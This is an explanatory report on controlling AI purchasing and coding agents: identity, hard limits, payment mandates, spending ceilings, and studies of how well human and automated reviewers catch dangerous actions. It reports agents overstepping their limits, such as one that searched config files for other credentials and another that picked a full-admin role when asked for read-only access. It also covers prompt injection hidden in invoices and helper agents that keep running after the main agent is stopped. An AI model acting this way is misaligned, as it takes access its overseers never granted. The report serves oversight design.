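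**Attribution** connects actions to agents and to the people behind them. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links that identity to an agent, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal case. An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, because two customers may use the same model with different tools and instructions. The ID can also carry certificates about, for example, which tools the agent has.

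Certificates are only as reliable as the checks behind them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

**Interaction** covers how agents deal with others. An agent channel is a separate entrance for agents to a service such as a booking site. If something goes wrong, the service can close that entrance and keep serving people. An oversight layer, of which the shop's gateway is a simple version, detects when an agent needs attention and lets someone step in.

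**Response** means detecting harm and repairing it. A supplier that receives a strange order could file an incident report, which would be especially useful if the agent ran on the shop's own computer, where no AI company could observe it. Rollbacks can undo some actions, but not a physical injury. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts.

Much of this is a research programme, and Chan and colleagues do not test whether it would reduce harm. They also warn that identification can threaten whistleblowers and others who need anonymity, and that a stolen ID could let a criminal pass as somebody else's agent. Faults in a protocol are also hard to remove once everyone depends on it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, because the system that directs internet traffic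 did not verify the routes that providers announced. Providers have been slow to adopt a version that allows verification.

There is still no settled way to identify agents. Tang and Saadé explain that online identity is mostly based on accounts, but an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions, perhaps for several people. Investigators need to know which agent acted, under whose authority, with which tools and through what chain of delegation. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards agency NIST was still asking how organisations might identify agents and what information an identity needs. NIST has also argued that an agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates it.

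Identifying AI agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported on the meeting and asked why people want to identify agents and what it would mean for those the agents act for. A shop wants to know which agent paid whom, but its customers may be less willing to let every website know whose agent is visiting.

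### Risk in the combination

Suppose the shop's agent and its permissions stay the same, but the bank starts sending payments instantly, so they can no longer be cancelled there. *Governing AI Economic Agency* (Donnat, 2026) argues that this kind of risk comes from the combination of an agent and the economy it enters, and that nobody can assess it by examining either one alone.

Donnat describes an agent by how independently it performs eight functions: perception, modelling (interpreting what it perceives), planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration (managing other agents), memory and learning. Two agents with the same overall autonomy can carry very different risks. One may plan freely but need a person to carry out its plans, while the other independently carries out plans made by a person. Donnat fairly criticises the five-level scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang for reducing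 autonomy to a single quantity. The accusation that they conflate autonomy with agency is less fair, because they define the two separately.

On the other side are six "gates" through which an agent enters the human economy:

- legal interfaces, such as whether its agreements bind anyone
- financial infrastructure, such as bank accounts and trading platforms
- digital infrastructure, such as websites and data services
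- physical infrastructure, such as warehouses and robots
- resources, mainly energy and computing power
- the labour market

Each gate can be open, closed or open on conditions. With *a* for the agent's configuration and *m* for the state of the gates, Donnat writes:

*A*actual ⊆ *A*practicable(*a*, *m*) ∩ *A*authorised(*a*, *m*) ⊆ *A*theoretical(*a*)

In words, the agent's actual actions are a subset of those that are both feasible and authorised, which are themselves a subset of those its abilities would allow in theory. The shop's model may be capable of trading shares, but it has no trading account, so trading is only theoretical. Paying a stranger is feasible with the shop's key, but the manager has not authorised it. However, the formula depends on the rules being enforced. Donnat acknowledges that agents can act outside the rules, and when one does, its actual actions are no longer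 a subset of the authorised ones.

Donnat's main example is a hypothetical trading firm. Its agent follows the news and devises strategies by itself, but it can trade only shares, within limits set by the firm and separately by the trading platform. Under competitive pressure, the managers remove the firm's limits and let the agent use derivatives. People must still sign for the firm's derivative positions, and the firm may have to post collateral. Later, a new law lets automated entities make binding commitments, and clearinghouses begin to accept positions directly from agents. The agent can then take on obligations faster than people can review them, and losses could spread to firms that did not know they were dealing with an agent. The managers' and regulators' changes created this risk together, though each was reasonable.

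The example concerns risk to the wider financial system. The firm itself could already have lost a large sum by the time its managers removed the limits, so a deployer shouldn't rely on gates that still protect everyone else to prevent its own losses. The example is also a thought experiment, and Donnat offers no data on how often such changes coincide.

Donnat proposes making access depend on the agent's configuration. An agent that can start and coordinate other agents might be allowed to make ordinary payments but need a verified person to co-authorise borrowing or buying shares. This is more selective than the ban on fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues favour. But it requires verifying the agent's configuration before granting access, and Donnat warns that agents may misrepresent it. The framework also covers only one agent at one boundary, and it rates autonomy as "high"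 or "low" without saying how to measure it.

### What the map leaves out

A map can be out of date by the end of the day because the agent gains access as it works. Many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, so an agent with the shop's mailbox may be able to enter any account registered to that address. It might also open an account with a new supplier to get a quote, and that account may still work a year later. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent that remembers a task from one that keeps the authority to act after the task is over.

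Agents can also gain access by hiring people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can advertise a job, choose an applicant and release the payment. A study of 303 jobs on the site attributed 99 to software connections of the kind agents use. Some of the advertised jobs involved impersonation or credential fraud. The study covered one site at one point in time, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is. But a person hired to visit a warehouse or use their own account gives the agent access that wouldn't appear in a list of its passwords.

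Helper agents create another gap in control. If the purchasing agent starts five helpers to collect quotes and gives each the mailbox password, the helpers may carry on after the manager stops the main agent. Chan and colleagues note that the access tokens websites issue today cannot link helpers to the agent that created them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any not on it. They would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges, or from delegating without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

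Letting an agent use a person's credentials causes two other problems. If the agent uses the night clerk's bank log-in, the bank records its payments as the clerk's, and the clerk may be blamed for them. Cancelling the password to stop the agent would also lock out the clerk, perhaps when the clerk needs to call back a payment. Giving the agent its own log-in solves both problems.

The shop can look for some of these gaps by comparing records. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a deployer who claims to log every external action has to compare the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach. For payments, this could be the bank statement. If the agent's log lists 150 payments and the statement lists 152, two payments are missing from the log, and the manager can look for a helper agent or a forgotten credential. A perfect match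 does not prove that every action was recorded, because some could be missing from both records. The statement covers only the account the shop asked about, so it would not include a purchase on the credit card saved in the browser.

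## Setting limits before the agent acts

The surest way to stop the purchasing agent from using the credit card saved in the browser is to delete the card. Nobody then has to watch for the agent using it. A hard limit works on the same principle. It is a restriction that software outside the agent enforces and the agent cannot waive.

The wealth manager Arca says it relies on limits of this kind. Its agents work on a client's affairs for up to ten days, for example preparing a plan to pay a tax bill, but they cannot move money, sell assets or write to the client. Neely (2026) points out in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* that this boundary holds even if everyone is tired by the end of the ninth day. He also warns that the adviser who reviews the plan may be approving it more than making the decision, because the agent has already picked the evidence and ranked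 the options.

### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

The manager could instead write "never pay more than $10,000" in the agent's prompt. This is worth doing because the agent will then propose fewer payments that are bound to fail. But the model also reads invoices, emails and suppliers' websites, and all of that text influences what it does. It may misinterpret the instruction, or follow a conflicting one that an attacker has hidden in an invoice (prompt injection).

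Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

An agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose log-in failed partway through a task. It searched the computer's configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another case, Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked this.

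### Where to enforce each limit

The agent that searched for other credentials could only find what someone had left within its reach. Least access means giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires, and it is the most basic of the limits a shop can set:

| Limit | How the shop might apply it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | The agent's key can read the stock database but not edit it | The database |
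| Isolated workspace | The agent runs on a computer with no staff passwords or saved cards, which can connect only to approved systems | The operating system and the network |
| Allowed recipients | The agent can pay only 20 suppliers, at account numbers the manager has confirmed | The gateway or the bank |
| Separate account | The agent pays from an account that never holds more than $60,000 | The bank |
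| Expiring credential | The payment key stops working after a day unless the manager renews it | The bank, or whoever issued the key |
| Spending and rate ceilings | The agent can spend only so much per payment, per hour and per day | The gateway, and the bank if it offers this |
| Actions never allowed | The agent cannot borrow money or add a supplier to the list | The bank and the gateway |

The gateway has more information about each purchase than the bank does, but it can't block payments that the agent makes by another route. The shop should therefore keep the payment key in the gateway and never give it to the agent, so that the agent can pay only by sending the gateway a request. The bank's limits are still useful because they apply even if someone misconfigures the gateway.

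Some products have a list of forbidden actions but rely on an AI model to recognise them. Claude Code's automated reviewer, for example, should never approve "hard denies", such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside address, but it can fail to recognise one. Withholding a permission from the agent's key is a stronger limit because it doesn't depend on recognising the action. If the key does not include permission to borrow money, any attempt to borrow with it will fail.

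### What the ceilings cap

Suppose the shop sets three ceilings: $10,000 per payment, $10,000 in any 60 minutes and $60,000 a day. Normal spending is $45,000 a day. Before each payment, the gateway adds the amount to what the agent has already spent in the period and refuses the payment if the total is too high. (It could also hold the payment for a person to review.)

| Fault | Without ceilings | With ceilings |
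|---|---|---|
| The agent adds two zeros to a $300 invoice | $30,000 in one payment | The gateway refuses the payment |
| The agent repeats a $300 payment every two seconds | $540,000 in an hour, if the account holds that much | At most $10,000 in an hour and $60,000 in a day |
| The agent buys a third more than the shop needs | $60,000 a day instead of $45,000 | The same, because no ceiling applies |

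The loop of repeated payments would reach the hourly ceiling in about a minute. It could resume as earlier payments fell outside the 60-minute window, and would use up the daily ceiling within about six hours. The ceilings give staff hours to discover the fault and withdraw the agent's access to the money.

A $10,000 hourly limit should apply to any 60-minute period. If the total reset on the hour, the agent could spend $10,000 at 1:59 and another $10,000 at 2:00. A daily total that resets at midnight has the same weakness, so the shop should count spending over the last 24 hours. The gateway also has to add each payment to the total before sending it. Otherwise, two helper agents could make requests at the same moment and both would pass the check, even if their payments together exceeded the limit.

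The $10,000 limit on each payment has no effect while the hourly limit is also $10,000, because any larger payment would exceed both. It becomes useful if the manager raises the hourly limit for a busy week. On an ordinary day, the agent cannot make a $10,000 payment because its routine purchases have already used about $1,875 of the hourly limit.

The last fault in the table is the hardest to catch. The daily ceiling has to be higher than normal spending, here by $15,000, so the agent can waste that much every day without having a purchase refused. The ceilings also don't ensure that the shop needed the other $45,000 worth of goods.

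### Small payments that add up

Suppose a fault makes the stock database show zero kettles, however many the shop has. At 6 p.m. on Friday the agent orders 40 kettles for $1,200. Two hours later the database still shows zero, so the agent orders 40 more, and it continues like this all weekend.

By the time the staff return at nine on Monday, the agent has placed 32 orders for a total of 1,280 kettles, costing $38,400. No manager would have approved that purchase, and as a single payment it would have exceeded the first ceiling. But the agent stays within all three ceilings. Each order is far below $10,000, and the kettles raise normal daily spending by only $14,400, to $59,400.

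A limit on the running total for each payee would catch this. If the shop normally spends $1,200 a week on kettles from this supplier, the manager might cap payments to that supplier at $3,000 in any seven days. The gateway would refuse the third order, at 10 p.m. on Friday, leaving the shop with 80 kettles too many. A limit for each product would also help if the agent spreads its orders over several suppliers.

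KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists many small transfers just under a limit as a warning sign of financial crime. The kettle orders look similar, although nobody is trying to evade anything.

Separate budgets for each payee cannot replace the overall ceiling, because every new payee increases what the agent can spend even though nobody has approved a larger total. The payment company Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee to an agent's authority unless that authority includes an overall ceiling. It applies the same rule when one payee replaces another, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

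### How a payment mandate works

A bank that enforces the shop's spending limits still doesn't know what the shop wanted to buy. A payment mandate, which is a signed, limited authority to buy, can supply some of that information. The seller and the payment companies can check the mandate before any money moves.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops secure login standards. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the agent's authority between two documents. The merchant checks the checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the payment companies check the payment mandate to see what it may pay. Both documents carry digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if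 someone changes the document after signing.

If the manager is available when the agent buys packaging, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart on the supplier's website. The supplier signs a record of the cart, including the final price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates for this cart and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model in it.
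3. The manager reads the details and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signature and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the supplier the token and the checkout mandate. The supplier checks that the cart is still the one the manager approved, then asks its payment processor to collect the money.
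6. The processor checks that the token, the payment mandate and the cart belong together. If they do, the payment goes ahead and the agent receives signed receipts.

The bank that issued the card can still decline the payment. AP2 requires ordinary program code to do all the checking, even if the supplier uses an AI agent to talk to its customers.

### When the user is absent

If the agent is to buy packaging at night, the manager signs "open" mandates beforehand, because there is no cart to approve yet. These mandates set conditions for a future purchase. They might allow 500 boxes of either of two types, from either of two suppliers, for at most $400. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets the manager restrict the payment card, the date and how often the agent may buy.

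The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart and presents them along with the open ones. The supplier and the credential provider check the manager's signature, the agent's signature and each condition that applies to them. If their software does not recognise a condition, it must treat it as unmet.

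In AP2's example, a customer authorises an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199. The authority expires after an hour. AP2 recommends making this period as short as the task allows.

When the manager is absent, software checks the purchase against only the conditions the manager thought to write down. If the manager specified "500 boxes" but forgot the size, an order for boxes that are too small passes every check. In such cases, AP2 limits how bad the purchase can be but does not guarantee a good one. The agent also drafts the conditions, so a manager who signs them without reading them may grant much more authority than the task needs. If the supplier or credential provider cannot tell whether a cart meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the cart directly.

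### Keeping a total across several companies

A $400 limit on one purchase is easy to check because the mandates and the cart contain all the necessary information. A monthly budget is harder to check because it requires a record of earlier purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the budget, but the fourth takes the total over $300. The card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so nothing about either gives an obvious reason to reject the purchase.

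AP2 lets users set a budget, but the companies checking the mandate have to track the total spent. As of mid-2026, Farigate, a gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, recorded budgets and limits on repeat purchases but did not yet enforce them. Even a mandate for one purchase could be used twice if a faulty agent presented it to two merchants at once. AP2 forbids the agent to do this, but it allows rather than requires payment companies to reject the second purchase.

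On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the shared standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", which would keep a common record of what a consumer has authorised. Companies involved in a payment could consult and update the record before, during and after each purchase. The public consultation closed on 30 September, and the draft does not oblige anyone to adopt the system.

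The card networks are building their own schemes. In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. The Paypers describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links a consumer's identity, instructions and purchases, and says it is aligned with AP2. Like AP2, Verifiable Intent has separate modes for users who confirm the final purchase and users who only set conditions. The project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, illustrates the second mode with a request for a tennis racket and some balls for less than $300 from a named shop. Mastercard also offers "agentic tokens", which replace the card number and can carry controls on individual transactions.

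Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had joined about two dozen firms to standardise authorisation and risk management for agents. The two networks are also competing to set the rules for who can give an agent permission to pay, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in November.

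The shop cannot yet rely on mandates for all its purchases. In late July, the software company Lumar, which tracks adoption of such standards, still classed AP2 as in early pilots. Under UCP, a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support for them. For any other supplier, the shop depends on its own gateway and its bank.

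### What limits cost

Every hard limit will sometimes block something the shop wants. If the shop needs to spend $90,000 on the day before a holiday sale, the daily ceiling blocks a third of that. A supplier not on the list may offer a better price at midnight, but the agent can't accept it until the manager confirms the account number. Running out of stock also costs money, so the strictest limits are not always the cheapest.

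Limits also need regular maintenance. Anthropic describes isolated workspaces for coding agents as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. It also says that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. The purchasing agent needs the network, so it can only be partly isolated, and staff have to update its list of approved connections whenever a supplier moves to a new website. Garner Health switched all 550 of its employees to Claude Code's automated reviewer and no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands.

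### How limits erode

People who are tired of interruptions tend to loosen the rules. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show how far this had gone among active users of Claude Code's command-line version:

- 49.5 percent had created a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command at all, and another 43 percent had rules that were almost as broad.
- The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
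- 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The 43 percent may not have realised how much they were allowing. A typical rule lets the agent run any program written in Python, a common programming language. A Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, so the rule permits almost anything, even though it seems to restrict the agent to one tool. The shop could make the same mistake by adding a large online marketplace to its list of approved suppliers, since the agent could then buy nearly any product from thousands of sellers.

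These figures cover programmers changing their own settings, so they don't measure how often businesses loosen spending limits. Anthropic also does not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in an isolated workspace, where the agent could do less damage. But a shop manager faces a similar temptation. After the third refused order in December, the manager might raise the daily ceiling to $500,000 and forget to lower it in January.

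The people in charge of the agent can still waive a hard limit, even though the agent cannot, so the shop also has to control who changes the limits. Claude Code suspends a user's broadest rules while its automated review is on, and restores them if the user switches back. Dakota accepts changes to a payment mandate only from a recognised signer. The shop's owner could keep the bank password needed to raise the ceilings, and have each increase expire after a week.

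## What people catch when asked to approve

Hard limits still let some harmful actions through, such as a $300 payment for packaging the shop doesn't need. The usual safeguard against these is an approval request, in which the agent waits for a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. Its value depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses.

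### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured this catch rate directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

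The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
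| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or the automated reviewer were enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent. The automated reviewer alone would have stopped 89.0 percent, so adding a person would have stopped six more out of more than a thousand.

Human approval adds less protection when people tend to miss the same dangers as software. The testers refused about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

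The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which a person pays less attention as they answer more approval requests.

The purchasing agent takes 400 consequential actions a day, so three clerks on eight-hour shifts would each have to answer about 133 requests. If each clerk caught 17 percent of the harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, they would catch 9.5 percent overall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and its model implies that a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. That result comes from modelling, not from observing people at work.

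### How far the result applies

Each tester faced one dangerous command, and the 1,053 separate decisions give the main figure a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. It is harder to know whether people would behave the same way elsewhere.

The testers could not lose their own files or leak their employer's code, so approving without checking was less reckless than it would have been at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The experiment also covered only one kind of task. A clerk might spot a $30,000 payment for packaging more easily than a programmer spots a dangerous command, but a wrong account number might be harder to spot than either.

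Anthropic's published results do not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked quickly from the start, and fatigue would explain less of the decline.

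Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where people have something to lose. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users chose how to work rather than being assigned a method, so the two groups may have been doing different things, and flagged sessions are not typical.

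Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it announced along with its decision to make automated review the default. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the case against constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11 percent of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting hidden instructions from attackers. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

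People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. They blocked 59.6 percent of these seven actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

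That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The difference may be because Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, had nothing else to do, and answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which were bad. The shop's clerk might get equally clear descriptions, but would also have hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Not everyone in Yan's study regarded the extra actions as harmful, either. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

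### Approval rates and catch rates

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, but we can infer very little from that rate alone about how carefully they read. If most requests are safe, a careful reviewer should approve most of them. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and two clerks each approve 970. One refuses all 10 harmful requests and 20 safe ones, while the other refuses 30 at random and probably catches none of the harmful ones.

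Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve whatever appears on the screen. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, and the user has a reason to get it right before the work begins. Comparing this rate with the rejection rate for single commands still doesn't measure attention, because someone may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, while most single commands really are routine. To measure the catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are harmful, as they did in the experiment.

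People's accounts of how they review requests are no substitute for testing what they catch. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. About three quarters said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They may well do so, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted such a check.

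A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The study therefore warns designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Otherwise, the shop's software could permanently stop requiring checks on a supplier because a tired clerk had kept clicking "approve".

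### Why attention fails

One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal after seeing it many times without consequence. Each safe request gives the clerk more reason to expect the next one to be safe. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One described checking a system's work at first and then deciding, "I can offload this. Let it do it."

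They then gave 36 programmers small tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The programmers knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, yet in the first round they found and fixed only 27.8 percent of these defects. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect. The time they spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

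A second cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had the agent order a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often defended them by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

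The third cause is that reviewers lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A manager who places an order personally knows why the shop needs it, which suppliers were late last month, and what else is on the way, but a clerk who sees only the agent's request knows none of this.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and other process plants. She noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

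Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, yet they then ask a person to check the machine. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

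The half-hour limit doesn't directly apply to approval requests, which arrive often and demand a response. But clicking "approve" may be much like writing down the numbers, since a person can do it correctly hundreds of times without taking in what they are approving.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

People can recover from tiredness overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents also does slower and more lasting damage.

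Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi start from Bainbridge's point about practice. People who hand a task to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. They then rely on shortcuts, such as taking a fluent explanation for a correct one. Companies may treat the resulting approvals as a sign of good performance and use them in training. If so, training would favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

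The paper contains no experiment of its own, and its evidence comes from several kinds of source:

- Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.
- A study that recorded brain activity found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model.
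- A review of research on students linked heavy reliance on AI dialogue systems to weaker critical thinking.
- Developers and others have described online how dull it is to supervise AI, including in an anonymous post on Reddit.

None of this research follows the same overseers for months to see whether their catch rate falls. The students and essay writers were using AI to help with their own work, not approving an agent's actions. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they took fewer before they had agents. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it is evidence of fatigue, not lost skill.

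*Looks Fine to Me* offers a small test of the longer-term claim. Participants with more experience of agentic tools were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects, although a group of 36 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Skill at the underlying task did matter, with beginners in Python resolving 16.7 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. If years of delegation erode such skill, catch rates will probably fall too, but evidence of this erosion among people who oversee agents is still indirect.

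Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. One piece of evidence for the objection is Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this to mean that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

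Some of the paper's remedies make sense whether the damage is temporary or lasting. An employer can require breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and make sure nobody approves actions they benefit from. Other remedies, such as having staff regularly do the work without AI, specifically address lost skill. In the shop, the clerk might spend one morning a week choosing suppliers and placing orders by hand.

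### Whether training restores attention

If inattention is the problem, training reviewers and showing them their mistakes might help. Dissanayake and colleagues partly tested this. After the first round, they showed the programmers how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects resolved rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent in the second round. Feedback may have caused much of this improvement, but every participant received it, so practice could also have contributed. The programmers still missed nearly half of the defects, and their confidence barely changed.

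The effect of a visible failure may also wear off quickly. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task straight after one in which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a single uneventful task can undo most of the benefit of seeing a failure. A clerk who has just caught a fraudulent invoice may read the next request carefully, but that care may fade over the hundred harmless requests that follow.

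Self-reports again look more encouraging. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people practised with compromised agents. Afterwards, over 90 percent of those who had perceived the risks reported being more cautious, but this figure is not a measured catch rate.

Reviewers who rarely see harmful requests could be shown planted ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge considered a related idea, making the automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, but rejected it because they would stop trusting the system. Planted requests might avoid this problem if the shop told its clerks about the practice, since they would know that some of the errors were not the agent's. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because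 their operators get the least experience with failures.

### Whether better requests would help

Training cannot help people catch a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py does not show what the file will do.

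*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to give reviewers better information. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

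They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
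| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

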